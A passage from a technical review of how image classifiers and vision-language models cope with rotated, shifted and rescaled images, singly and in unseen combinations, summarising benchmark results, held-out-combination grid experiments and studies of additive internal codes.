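Augmentation greatly improved the CIFAR-10 result and raised worst-case accuracy on MNIST from 26.0 to 95.8 per cent. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by 10 points. Accuracy on randomly transformed ImageNet images rose from 63.4 to 68.6 per cent, so the network learned something about transformed images, but not enough to classify each photograph correctly at every setting. Widening the training range to rotations of 40 degrees and translations of 13 per cent of the image made little difference.

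Worst-of-10 training did much better on ImageNet and kept the accuracy on unchanged photographs. The last row of the table adds a vote at test time. The network classifies several copies of the input, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 per cent of the image, and the most common label wins. Voting helps because most rotations and shifts are harmless, so the other copies usually outvote a bad one. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, however, voting lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6 to 80.4 per cent, because the copies were unfamiliar to the network.

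After worst-of-10 training, the formula for independent failures predicts 49.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, below the measured 52.8, and 74.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, above the measured 69.2. Even if the failures in the two separate searches overlap as little as possible, the network classifies 73.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly in both, so at least 4 in every 100 fail only under a combination. Training covered exactly the range of the test, and with only three numbers to vary, the space is far too small to explain the errors. Yet close to half of the ImageNet photographs had at least one setting that produced an error, and the network misclassified about half of those to begin with.

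### Scaling and vision transformers

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) also tests scaling, using two residual networks and two vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, and most current vision-language models contain one. Maheshwari applied each transformation separately to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives some of the results for the smaller model of each type.

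| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| Rotated by 25 degrees | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Shifted right by a quarter of the width | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Shrunk to half the width and height | 59.5 | 58.8 |
| Shrunk to 0.3 of the width and height | 25.1 | 27.3 |

The two designs behave almost identically. Small changes have little effect, since shifting the image by a tenth of its width lowers either model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, but severe shrinking reduces accuracy drastically.

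Maheshwari did not test the transformations together. If a 25-degree rotation, a quarter-width shift and a halving of size caused independent failures, combining them would reduce accuracy to about 51 per cent for ResNet-50 and about 50 per cent for the transformer. A measured accuracy near 50 per cent would therefore not suggest that the transformations make each other's effects worse, even though it is well below the 76 per cent on unchanged images.

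When a combination includes shrinking, accuracy might be higher than the single-factor scores suggest. A full-size picture that moves right by a quarter of its width loses a quarter of its area, but a half-size picture can move the same distance and stay inside the frame. Rotation interacts with size in the same way, because the corners of a small tilted picture remain visible. Nobody can therefore infer joint accuracy from single-factor scores when scaling is involved.

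### Position, size and orientation in vision-language models

Fan and colleagues' V2R-Bench comes closest in design to a joint test of vision-language models, since its variants combine position, size, angle and background. Two of its tasks are deliberately basic. In one, the model names an object from 90 classes, and in the other it says which of eight directions an arrow points in. Guessing would score about 1 per cent on objects and 12.5 per cent on arrows.

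The main table has no score for an object that is moved, turned and resized at once. The scores below each average over the variants of one factor. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest of the 21 models, correctly named only 31.5 per cent of the objects in the position test, 29.8 per cent in the orientation test and 31.9 per cent in the size test. On arrows it scored between 69.5 and 79.9 per cent. Most of the open models named between 5 and 7 per cent of the objects in the position and orientation tests.

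Many scores in that table are also suspiciously similar. The rows for InternVL-Mono and LLaMA3.2-11B-V, models from different developers, are identical in all eight accuracy columns. Those for LLaVA-1.5, InternVL-2, InternVL-2.5 and MiniCPM-V-2.6 differ from them by no more than 0.7 points in any column. In many rows, the orientation and background scores also match to the decimal, although they come from different variations. Separate measurements of different models are unlikely to agree so closely. The broad finding that open models of 2023 and 2024 did badly on these tasks may well hold, but the table is poor evidence for how the models rank or which factor hurts accuracy most.

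Its robustness scores need similar care. They combine several measures, including how little a model's accuracy varies across the variants and how similar its answers stay, so a model that is nearly always wrong can score well. For example, Phi-3-Vision has a robustness of 100 for object orientation but an accuracy of 1.8 per cent.

The benchmark comes closest to a combined result with heatmaps of accuracy by position and object size. The analysis focuses mainly on the LLaVA family of models and discusses the two factors separately. Accuracy falls as the object shrinks and levels off at its minimum once the object covers about a hundredth of the image, or a tenth of its width and height. Unexpectedly, several models read arrows better near the edges than in the middle. LLaMA3.2-11B-V scored 35.9 per cent near the edges and 27.2 per cent in the middle. For objects, the difference was mostly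 tiny. Fan and colleagues do not compare the heatmaps with the accuracy that the size and position effects would jointly predict, so it remains unclear whether a bad position reduces accuracy more for small objects than for large ones.

They also tested where models lose the information. A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, a small connecting network called a projector, and a language model that writes the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output recovered the arrow's direction 82.6 per cent of the time, while one trained on the projector's output did so 11.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In Qwen2-VL, whose encoder was trained together with its language model, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent after the projector. In some models, then, the failure to report orientation arises after the encoder has captured it.

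Training on more varied images brought limited improvement. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to too little data, since covering the variations would require many more variants, but they still conclude that the weakness is architectural. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, because the same architecture might have improved more with enough examples.

### Photographs, sketches and unfamiliar scripts

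*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (April 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro and four open Qwen models, though OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Each question shows two pictures. In a matching pair, the second is a rotated or shrunken copy of the first, and in a non-matching pair it is a transformed copy of something else. The pictures include photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, as well as printed English letters and 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts.

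| Accuracy (%), guessing = 50 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated photographs | 99.5 | 92.7 | 64.6 |
| Rotated sketches | 92.3 | 86.5 | 52.8 |
| Rotated printed English letters | 74.3 | 89.3 | 65.8 |
| Rotated characters, 50 scripts | 75.6 | 76.9 | 56.6 |
| Shrunken printed English letters | 98.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Shrunken characters, 50 scripts | 79.7 | 82.6 | 77.0 |

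Performance drops as the pictures lose familiar content. With photographs, a model can answer by naming the object in each picture, because a dog and a rotated dog are both dogs. With an unfamiliar character, it has to compare shapes. The decline from photographs to rare scripts is consistent with the study's explanation that models rely on recognition when they seem to be reasoning about geometry.

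Most errors were wrong "no" answers, especially among the open models. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, rejected 99.8 per cent of the false character pairs but accepted only 13.5 per cent of the true rotations. Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped some models considerably. On characters from the Malayalam script, GPT-5.2 went from accepting 34 per cent of true rotations to accepting 85 per cent, with almost no increase in false acceptances, while Gemini-2.5-Pro did not improve. The size of GPT-5.2's improvement suggests that some of the measured weakness comes from how a model interprets the question, and only the rest from limits in what it can perceive.

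Models in the study did worse on rotation than on scaling, but the wording of the prompts may explain some of the gap. The rotation prompt asks whether rotating the first image can produce the second, while the scaling prompt asks whether the two images show the same character and tells the model to ignore size.

All six models scored 100 per cent when asked to name the object in a pair of photographs. This is weak evidence that they tolerate rotation, because each pair includes the upright original and the model has only seven names to choose from. A model could answer from the original and ignore the copy.

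The tests cover rotation and scaling separately and do not cover translation. A natural next test would use a copy of an unfamiliar character that is both rotated and shrunken. Across the 50 scripts, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 55 per cent of the true rotations and 75 per cent of the true shrunken copies. If those failures were independent, it would accept about 41 per cent of copies with both changes.

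### Single transformations on other current models

The remaining tests from 2025 and 2026 make one kind of edit at a time, and several report a total that is easy to mistake for a combined result. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) measures how often a model changes its answer after a small edit to the image. The edits were a sideways shift of up to 16 pixels, a 30-degree rotation, a rescaling to 0.9 of the original size, padding or cropping, and a line of text on top. At least one of the shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19 per cent of images, while rotation changed it for 15 per cent and rescaling for 8 per cent. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 17 per cent for shifts, 16 per cent for rotation and 6 per cent for rescaling.

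Those figures have the same imbalance as the worst-case searches on MNIST and ImageNet. Each image received eight shifts but only two rotations, so shifting had more chances to change the answer. GPT-4o changed its answer on 8 per cent of individual shifts and 8 per cent of individual rotations.

In the row labelled "Any", at least one kind of edit changed GPT-4o's answer for 93 per cent of images. This figure comes almost entirely from overlaid text, which alone changed the answer for 92 per cent. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested each edit separately and did not shift and rotate the same image.

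Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested newer open models on almost the same set of edits and also reported an "Any" figure, which was 37.6 per cent for the smallest Qwen3-VL model. The larger models were more accurate, but their answers were no more stable under the edits. Between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models, accuracy rose from 47 to 53 per cent and the "Any" figure rose from 47 to 67 per cent.

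Stability and accuracy need separate reporting because many answers can change with little net effect on accuracy. In one set of about 28,000 shifted images, the small Qwen3-VL model went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times. These 1,312 changes lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points, which a test of random accuracy would barely detect. Rotation was less symmetrical, with 390 losses and 262 gains in about 7,000 images, which lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

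Image encoders tested on their own are also more accurate on shifted images than on rotated ones. *What DINO saw* (2026) transformed each image and ran it through DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled images. It then returned the resulting features to their original arrangement and used them to label each region of the picture. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.762 for unchanged images, 0.760 for images shifted with wrap-around at the edges, and 0.456 for images rotated by a quarter turn.

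Worst-case searches on recent transformers have covered shifts only. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), the worst wrap-around shifts found within 6 pixels in each direction lowered the accuracy of ordinary transformers by 25 per cent of its original value for the smallest model and 14 per cent for a larger one. Engstrom and colleagues ran the same kind of search but included rotations. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP encoders under nine common edits, such as compression and blurring, but did not include rotations, shifts or changes of size.

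*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests 11 open vision-language models on 49 distortions, applied one at a time. Only the "affine" distortion, which can combine rotation, translation and scaling, could in principle serve as a joint test. The suite also has separate rotation and shear distortions, but no plain shift or change of object size, so the affine score cannot be compared with the scores of its parts. On a benchmark of everyday visual questions, neither rotation nor the affine distortion was among the five most damaging distortions at the highest strength for any of the nine main models.

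The most damaging distortion was "upsample", a form of resampling that lowered those models' accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that interpolation disturbs the small patches that the encoder cuts each image into. A joint test of current models would therefore need to resample the image equally often in every condition. Otherwise, errors caused by resampling could be mistaken for failures on combinations.

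## Recognising familiar values in unseen combinations

Testing held-out combinations requires an experimenter who controls the training set and so knows which sizes, angles and positions occurred together in it.

### The grid design

In a table with six sizes as rows and six angles as columns, each of the 36 cells is one combination. The experimenter trains a network on some cells and tests it on others, keeping at least one trained cell in every row and column. Every test cell is then a held-out combination with no out-of-range values.

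The design also separates the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Training on 12 cells with 300 images each uses 3,600 images, as does training on 30 cells with 120 images each. If the network trained on 30 cells does better on the test cells, the improvement comes from the extra combinations.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, built such grids with object category on one axis and "viewpoint" on the other. In two of their main datasets, viewpoint means position or size.

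| Dataset | Categories | Viewpoints | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Position | 9 digits | 9 places in a 3 × 3 layout | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | 9 digits | 9 sizes | 54,000 |
| iLab-2M (photographed toys) | 6 kinds of vehicle | 6 camera directions | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars (computer renderings) | 5 car models | 5 ranges of 18 degrees | 3,400 |

They first set aside the test cells, one in each row and column, and never trained any network on them. From the remaining cells they drew training sets that covered more and more combinations but always had the same number of images. They trained convolutional networks from scratch to classify both the category and the viewpoint, and scored them by the geometric mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either one is low.

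### More combinations from the same number of images

On all four datasets, accuracy on the held-out cells rose substantially as the number of trained cells grew. Accuracy on new images from the trained cells fell somewhat, because each cell supplied fewer images and each category looked more varied.

Training on more cells also makes it more likely that some trained viewpoint is close to a tested one, which could explain the rise in accuracy. To rule this out, Madan and colleagues repeated the experiment, adding the nearest viewpoints first and the most distant last. Accuracy still rose, even though each addition made the training set less like the test images.

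Every held-out cell in these grids pairs an object with one geometric change, such as a 7 in the top left corner. No cell combines a size with an angle or an angle with a position. Part of the success with position also came from the network's design. Removing the last pooling step, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image, reduced recognition of digits in held-out positions to the baseline level.

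The same experiments compared shared and separate networks for predicting category and viewpoint. The shared network had one stack of layers that branched only at the end into an output for each task, while the separate networks had no layers in common. The shared network did as well or slightly better on trained cells, but the separate networks were far more accurate on held-out cells for each of five network designs. Separate networks still beat a widened shared network with eight times as many neurons, so size does not explain the gap. Networks that shared only their early layers scored in between.

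Madan and colleagues looked for the cause in single neurons. For each neuron they recorded the average activity in every cell of the grid, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and computed two numbers. Selectivity compares the average activity for the neuron's favourite category, â, with its average for all the others, ā:

selectivity = (â − ā) ÷ (â + ā)

A neuron's invariance is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest activity across viewpoints of the category that activates it most. Its specialisation score is the geometric mean of its selectivity and invariance.

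Suppose a neuron's activity averages 0.9 for one car model, staying between 0.8 and 1.0 as the viewpoint changes, and averages 0.1 for other cars. Its selectivity and invariance are both 0.8, and so is its score. Another neuron has an activity of 1.0 for the front of that car and 0.1 for everything else. It averages 0.28 for the car, so its selectivity is 0.47, its invariance is 0.1, and its score is about 0.22. The first neuron can identify the car from an angle at which the network was never trained on it, while the second is useful only for the front view. Viewpoint neurons are scored in the same way, with the roles of car model and viewpoint swapped.

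The typical score rose with the number of trained cells and was higher in the separate networks, the same pattern as accuracy on held-out cells. A network that must report both answers from the same layers has to keep both kinds of information, which would make specialisation harder. However, the link between the score and accuracy is a correlation, as the experiments did not change the neurons to see whether accuracy changed with them.

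### Angle and position held out together

Schott and colleagues held out combinations of geometric factors from training. They trained more than 2,000 models, covering 17 learning methods, to predict the value of every factor in an image, namely the object's size, angle and position. This task requires equivariance rather than invariance.

Their simplest relevant dataset is dSprites, which contains 737,280 small black-and-white pictures, one for every combination of three shapes (a square, an ellipse and a heart), six sizes, 40 angles, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The networks trained on every picture that had at least one of the first four angles, the first three horizontal positions or the first three vertical positions. Training therefore included all 40 angles, but only four of them for objects away from two edges of the picture. The test covered the rest, about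 74 per cent of all pictures.

Training sets in this benchmark always held roughly 30 per cent of the images. One of the paper's tables has the headings for training and test shares swapped, which is probably why some later descriptions put the training share at 70 per cent.

MPI3D, the most realistic of the datasets, contains photographs of objects on a robotic arm that moves along two axes, each with 40 settings. Each training photograph had one of the first six settings on at least one axis. Separate splits tested values outside the training range, such as the two largest sizes or the seven rightmost positions in dSprites.

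The table gives selected R² scores, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means every predicted value was exactly right, and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. The dSprites scores come from a version with angles below 90 degrees, because a square looks the same after every quarter turn.

| Network | dSprites, random split | dSprites, held-out combinations | dSprites, out-of-range values | MPI3D, random split | MPI3D, held-out combinations | MPI3D, out-of-range values |
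|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 100 | 53 | 78 | 100 | 35 | 18 |
| The same type with pixel coordinates as extra input (CoordConv) | 100 | 99 | 77 | 99 | 28 | 15 |
| Spatial transformer | 100 | 39 | 63 | 100 | 16 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 81 | 69 | 100 | 26 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 100 | 56 | 68 | 100 | 24 | 54 |
| DenseNet | 100 | 98 | 74 | 100 | 44 | 7 |

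All the models struggled on the benchmark as a whole, as Schott and colleagues concluded, but two of them handled the unseen combinations of angle and position in dSprites almost perfectly. The spatial transformer, despite its module for geometric changes, did worse than the plain network with the same layers.

None of them came close on MPI3D. Schott and colleagues attributed the difficulty to three-dimensional rotation, which hides parts of the object. The difference between the splits probably matters too. Only the combination of three values is new in dSprites, and every pair of values, such as an angle and a horizontal position, occurs somewhere in training. In MPI3D, the pair of arm settings is itself new.

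Schott and colleagues also tested networks on images in which only one factor was outside the training range. The networks still estimated the other factors almost as well as before, so an unfamiliar size need not spoil a network's estimate of the angle. The networks' estimates of the out-of-range factor were too close to the training average. For example, a network trained on horizontal positions 0 to 24, with an average of 12, would typically place an object at position 30 somewhere between 12 and 24. Different architectures made strongly correlated errors.

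### Redrawing the missing pictures

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested the popular idea that disentangled representations help networks handle unseen combinations. A representation is disentangled if each number in it tracks one factor, such as size or angle. A network with such a representation ought to be able to combine a familiar size with a familiar angle by setting both numbers. The study used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then redraw it from that list, and compared how well they redrew combinations missing from the training set.

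Their mildest test on dSprites divided the range of each of the five factors into three parts, giving 243 blocks, and left one block out of the training set. That block contained fairly small ellipses in the bottom right corner at angles from 120 to 240 degrees. All the models reconstructed these ellipses, whether or not their representations were disentangled. But the training set included very similar pictures on every side of the missing block, so the models may merely have interpolated.

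A harder test removed every square in the right half of the picture, about a sixth of the dataset, from the training data. Other shapes still appeared on the right, and squares on the left. All the models failed to draw squares on the right. Those with entangled representations drew a blob in the correct place, and those with more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. Even a network given the true factor values as input, which are perfectly disentangled by construction, did not draw the square.

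Removing large squares, or squares turned by more than 90 degrees, gave similar results. The rotation result is hard to interpret because a square turned by 120 degrees looks like one turned by 30 degrees, which the training set included. The evidence for size and position is clearer. All three versions combine a shape with only one geometric factor, so they don't test combinations of geometric factors.

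In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues asked whether the encoder puts a new combination in the wrong place in latent space or the decoder cannot draw it. According to *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), they argued that the networks had never learned to divide an image into its parts. A network that cannot do this cannot change one property of one object and leave the rest alone.

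Tonnaer repeated the tests in a doctoral thesis with an autoencoder that represents transformations, such as shifting an object, as linear operations on its internal code. On dSprites he confirmed the earlier pattern. The models coped with the single missing block, less well with missing ranges, and hardly at all with out-of-range values, largely regardless of disentanglement. This autoencoder design showed some advantage on one simple dataset, Square, and none on the other three.

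### How new is a new combination?

These tests differ in how much of the training data resembles the test images, so two papers can report opposite results about the same network. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) propose a common scale. They count how many factor values each test image shares with the most similar training image, and call the minimum over all test images c. With three factors, c = 3 is an ordinary test on familiar combinations, and c = 0 allows values that never appeared in training.

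A school bus in a picture may be tilted, small or near the edge. With c = 2, the training set leaves out only pictures with all three changes, so the network can still train on small, tilted buses in the centre. With c = 1, the network trains only on buses with at most one of the changes. This setting comes closest to testing whether tolerance to each change gives tolerance to all of them together.

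Earlier strict tests held out one pair of factors at a time and trained a new model for each pair. Six factors form 15 pairs, so each architecture needed 15 training runs. The new procedure removes the chosen block of combinations for every pair, then trains each model once on what is left, however many factors there are. For larger c, it does the same with sets of three or more factors.

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets. No model worked at c = 0, almost all were perfect on familiar combinations, and between these extremes accuracy mostly rose with c. On dSprites, most models scored close to 100 per cent when c was at least 2 but struggled at c = 1. These models chose among discrete values, whereas those of Schott and colleagues estimated numbers, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

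An answer counts as correct only if every factor is right, which lowers the scores when there are many factors. The single-run procedure also gave scores 11.6 per cent lower on average than the older method of testing pair by pair, partly because it removes 40 per cent of the images from training instead of 10 per cent. The ranking of the model families was mostly the same under both methods.

The strongest networks again had a separate sub-network for each factor. They beat ConvNeXt, the best standard design, by 21 per cent on average. On MPI3D, separate sub-networks raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 41.6 to 70.8 per cent. However, they need four to seven times as many parameters. Pretrained networks generally did worse than the same designs trained from scratch.

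### Rotation about a new axis

Because angles wrap around, the clearest case of an out-of-range rotation is in three dimensions, where an object can turn about an axis that never varied in training. Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023) tested this in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, using 10,000 computer-generated bent paperclips. A change of view alters a paperclip's projected shape but hides very little of its surface. Each clip was its own class, so the network had to tell it from all the others.

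The training set contained 1 to 12 evenly spaced views, all made by turning the clips about the vertical axis. The test covered rotations about all three axes, and about two axes at once in steps of 10 degrees. With one or two training views, a ResNet-18 recognised a clip only near those views. With three or more, it also recognised views in between, and did so better than matching each view to its nearest training view would allow.

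The network did not generalise well to rotations about the other two axes, one of which is the line of sight. Even after training on 12 views spread over a full turn, it had trouble when the same clip was tilted in the picture plane. Training on more classes improved generalisation. The findings also held for chairs, other architectures including vision transformers, and inputs that gave the clip's coordinates directly.

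This is a failure on out-of-range values, because the tilt was zero in every training image. The experiment did not test a network trained on some clips turned about one axis and others about another. Generalisation was also limited along the trained axis. With training views at −15 and +15 degrees, the network did better at 0 degrees than at 30, although both are 15 degrees from a training view.

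### More combinations or more images

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested whether enlarging a dataset alone helps. Their grids have two factors with n values each, and each value occurs in training with exactly k values of the other factor. With n = 6 and k = 2, size 1 appears with angles 1 and 2, size 2 with angles 2 and 3, and so on, until size 6 appears with angles 6 and 1. The network trains on nk of the n² cells, here 12 of 36, so coverage is k/n.

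Most of their results concern colour and shape. The datasets pair digits with colours, shapes with colours, animals with backgrounds, and the size of an object with its colour. Only dSprites pairs two geometric factors, size and angle, and each takes six values. They used only the heart, the one shape without a rotational symmetry, and let its position vary freely. The results from the other datasets apply to rotation, position and scale by analogy.

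They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch with one output for each factor. They selected the training checkpoint with the best accuracy on the unseen combinations, which no user of a real system can do, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on performance.

With n = 3 and k = 2, six of the nine cells are in the training set. The networks got almost every image from those cells right, but accuracy on the other three fell by 27 to 95 per cent depending on the dataset. In each dataset, accuracy on one factor fell by only 3 to 17 per cent, while accuracy on the other fell sharply. For coloured digits, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78 per cent.

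To test the effect of using more images, they set n = 3 and k = 1 and increased the number of images fourfold, from 7,500 to 30,000 on two datasets and up to 120,000 on dSprites and a set of irregular shapes. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 per cent below accuracy on trained ones.

Part of this failure follows from the experiment's design. With k = 1, every small heart has one angle, every medium heart a second and every large heart a third. A network that calls a heart "small" because of its angle makes no errors in training, and adding images from the same three cells cannot reveal that it is using the wrong cue. The MPI3D experiment is better evidence because it used k = 2, and extra images still did not help.

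Accuracy on unseen cells rose with more combinations, both when k increased with n fixed and when n increased with k fixed. Increasing n with k fixed lowers coverage, which for k = 2 falls from 67 per cent at n = 3 to 20 per cent at n = 10. Coverage alone is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy, and the number of different values matters as well. The pairing of size and angle followed the same trend as the others.

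For coloured digits, a ResNet-50 trained on 60,000 images got 66.0 per cent of the unseen combinations right when it had trained on 40 per cent of all combinations, and 95.1 per cent when it had trained on 80 per cent. A vision transformer scored 71.0 and 94.5 per cent. On the irregular shapes, with 13 of every 14 combinations in training, the transformer scored 66.0 per cent with 60,000 images and 57.3 per cent with 120,000.

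### When codes add up

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh also examined the networks' internal codes, the lists of numbers from which the last layer reads its answers. They fitted a separate vector to each value of each factor and measured how much of the code the sum of two vectors explains. A code is linearly factored if the sum explains all of it, so that

code(small, tilted) = vector(small) + vector(tilted)

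On four datasets, none of which pairs two geometric factors, the results showed three phases as the share of combinations seen in training grew. Below about 10 per cent, the codes did not contain reliable information about both factors. At moderate coverage, a simple classifier trained on all combinations could recover both factors perfectly, but accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80 per cent. Above about 75 per cent, the sum of the two factors' vectors explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in the code, the vectors were nearly perpendicular, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90 per cent on most datasets.

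Additive codes would be a great advantage, because they make the code of an unseen combination predictable from seen ones. Suppose the network has trained on size 1 with angle 2, size 2 with angle 2, and size 2 with angle 3. Then

code(1, 3) = code(1, 2) − code(2, 2) + code(2, 3)

since the vectors for size 2 and angle 2 cancel. With k = 2, a chain of such steps links every cell of the grid to the trained ones. With k = 1, no two trained cells share a row or column, and the method cannot start.

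Uselis, Dittadi and Oh proved that k = 2 is enough in general. If the codes are exactly additive and the two factors' vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions, a linear classifier fitted to two combinations per value labels all n(n − 2) unseen combinations correctly. With 40 sizes and 40 angles, that means training on 80 of the 1,600 combinations. The number needed for training grows in proportion to n, while the total grows with n².

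They mistakenly treat the 2n equations for the vectors as independent in their printed proof, but the equations for cells (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on add up to the same total as the remaining ones. The conclusion still holds because they also centre the vectors so that each factor's vectors sum to zero, which supplies the missing condition.

The requirement on dimensions, which keeps the vectors distinct enough for a classifier to separate, is a more serious restriction for geometry. The paper acknowledges that the requirement can fail when a factor has many values, since these may lie in a low-dimensional space. For example, sizes might well lie along a single curve, and angles around a ring.

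The theorem also assumes that a network's codes are already additive, whereas the networks trained from scratch reached such codes only after training on most of the grid. It therefore explains why a network with a good representation would need few examples of a new pair of factors, but offers little help in training a network from a few combinations. The 2026 theorem by the same three researchers shows the reverse, that success on all combinations implies additive codes.

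### Encoders trained on large image collections

Large pretrained encoders might already have additive codes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with the first version of DINO, and two large vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP. They froze each encoder, estimated the vectors from two combinations per value, and classified the unseen combinations assuming the codes were additive.

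Results were far above chance but well short of perfect. In every dataset the best encoder exceeded 90 per cent on at least one factor. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, which was trained without captions, did best on size, angle and shape. DINOv2 therefore has the more useful codes for geometric factors. "Unseen" here means only that the classifier had not trained on those combinations. Nobody knows which of them appeared in the encoder's training images.

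They also dropped the assumption and trained small classifiers on the frozen codes. The table shows how accurate these classifiers were on unseen combinations of the irregular shapes as the share of combinations in their training set grew.

| Accuracy (%) by share of combinations in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
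| Vision transformer, DINOv2 | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |

These classifiers had two hidden layers. Linear classifiers did worse on the transformers' codes, reaching 86 per cent for DINOv2 and 76 per cent for CLIP at the highest coverage, so some of the information is encoded non-linearly. It is uncertain how far the table applies to rotation, because the paper lists the dataset's two factors as shape and colour in one place and as shape and orientation in another.

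## Carrying out or drawing unseen combinations

A model that outputs a transformed picture, rather than just a label, must apply the right operations by the right amounts. Some experiments give the model a picture and a list of operations. Others give it only the values, such as a radius and a position, and ask it to draw the object.

### Sequences of operations on a grid

The COGITAO grid puzzles of Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues use 28 operations, including moving an object by one cell, turning it by 90 degrees, and mirroring, cropping or recolouring it. The model gets the operations as a code, and its answer counts as correct only if every cell of the resulting grid is right.

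One experiment uses the operations move up, rotate by 90 degrees and mirror. The network trains on each operation alone and on pairs of them, but never on "move up, then rotate" or "rotate, then move up". It is then tested on those two sequences, so it has already seen every symbol in the test's code. A second version leaves the single operations out of training. A third trains on single operations and all pairs, and tests on sequences of three. Each version also has four experiments with other sets of operations, such as recolouring, padding and filling holes. Only one of the five experiments pairs a rotation with a translation.

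Each of the four networks was a transformer with about a million parameters, trained from scratch on 100,000 grids. The grid-adapted network has extra information about the positions of cells and objects. The looped network applies the same layer repeatedly and learns when to stop. LLaDA is a language-model design that fills in a masked answer over 32 steps. The table gives averages over the five experiments.

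| Grids entirely correct (%) | Plain | Grid-adapted | Looped | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on singles and pairs, tested on familiar sequences | 16.5 | 59.8 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| The same networks, withheld pair | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained on pairs only, tested on familiar sequences | 17.8 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 46.2 |
| The same networks, withheld pair | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained on singles and all pairs, tested on familiar sequences | 29.4 | 63.3 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
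| The same networks, sequences of three | 4.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The plain transformer's failure on new sequences is weak evidence because it had barely learned its training task. The looped network's fall from 81 per cent to almost zero is much stronger evidence. Networks of all four designs reached at least 99 per cent on a single move and 97 per cent on a single rotation when trained on that operation alone, so the individual operations were not the obstacle.

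More data did not help either. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues retrained the grid-adapted network on the move, rotate and mirror experiment with up to a million grids, but accuracy on the withheld pair never exceeded 0.1 per cent. In the run with a million grids, 73 per cent of the outputs were exactly what one of the trained sequences would have produced, so the network was usually carrying out a familiar sequence instead of the requested one. In the other three runs, between 0 and 17 per cent of outputs matched a trained sequence. Networks with 25 million parameters did no better than small ones.

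The task was easier when every operation was a move. The grid-adapted network then got 30 to 51 per cent of the withheld pairs right and 8 to 30 per cent of the sequences of three.

This training design limits what we can conclude from the failures. Three operations give three single-step programs and nine ordered pairs, so a network with two of the pairs held out trains on at most ten programs, however many grids it processes. It can fit the training data by learning a fixed routine for each code, and nothing in training discourages that.

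Unfamiliar object sizes lowered accuracy less than unfamiliar sequences of operations did. Networks trained on one operation with objects of up to 5 by 5 cells got 23 to 27 per cent of the grids right when tested on objects of 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 cells, compared with 58 to 92 per cent at familiar sizes.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave the puzzles to five general-purpose language models, using 50 prompts per test with five worked examples in each. The newest model was a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the scores date from early 2026 at the latest.

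| Correct answers out of 50, operations named in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair that the examples demonstrate | 39 | 19 |
| New pair, examples include single operations | 14 | 4 |
| New pair, examples include only other pairs | 11 | 0 |
| Longer new sequence | 24 | 6 |

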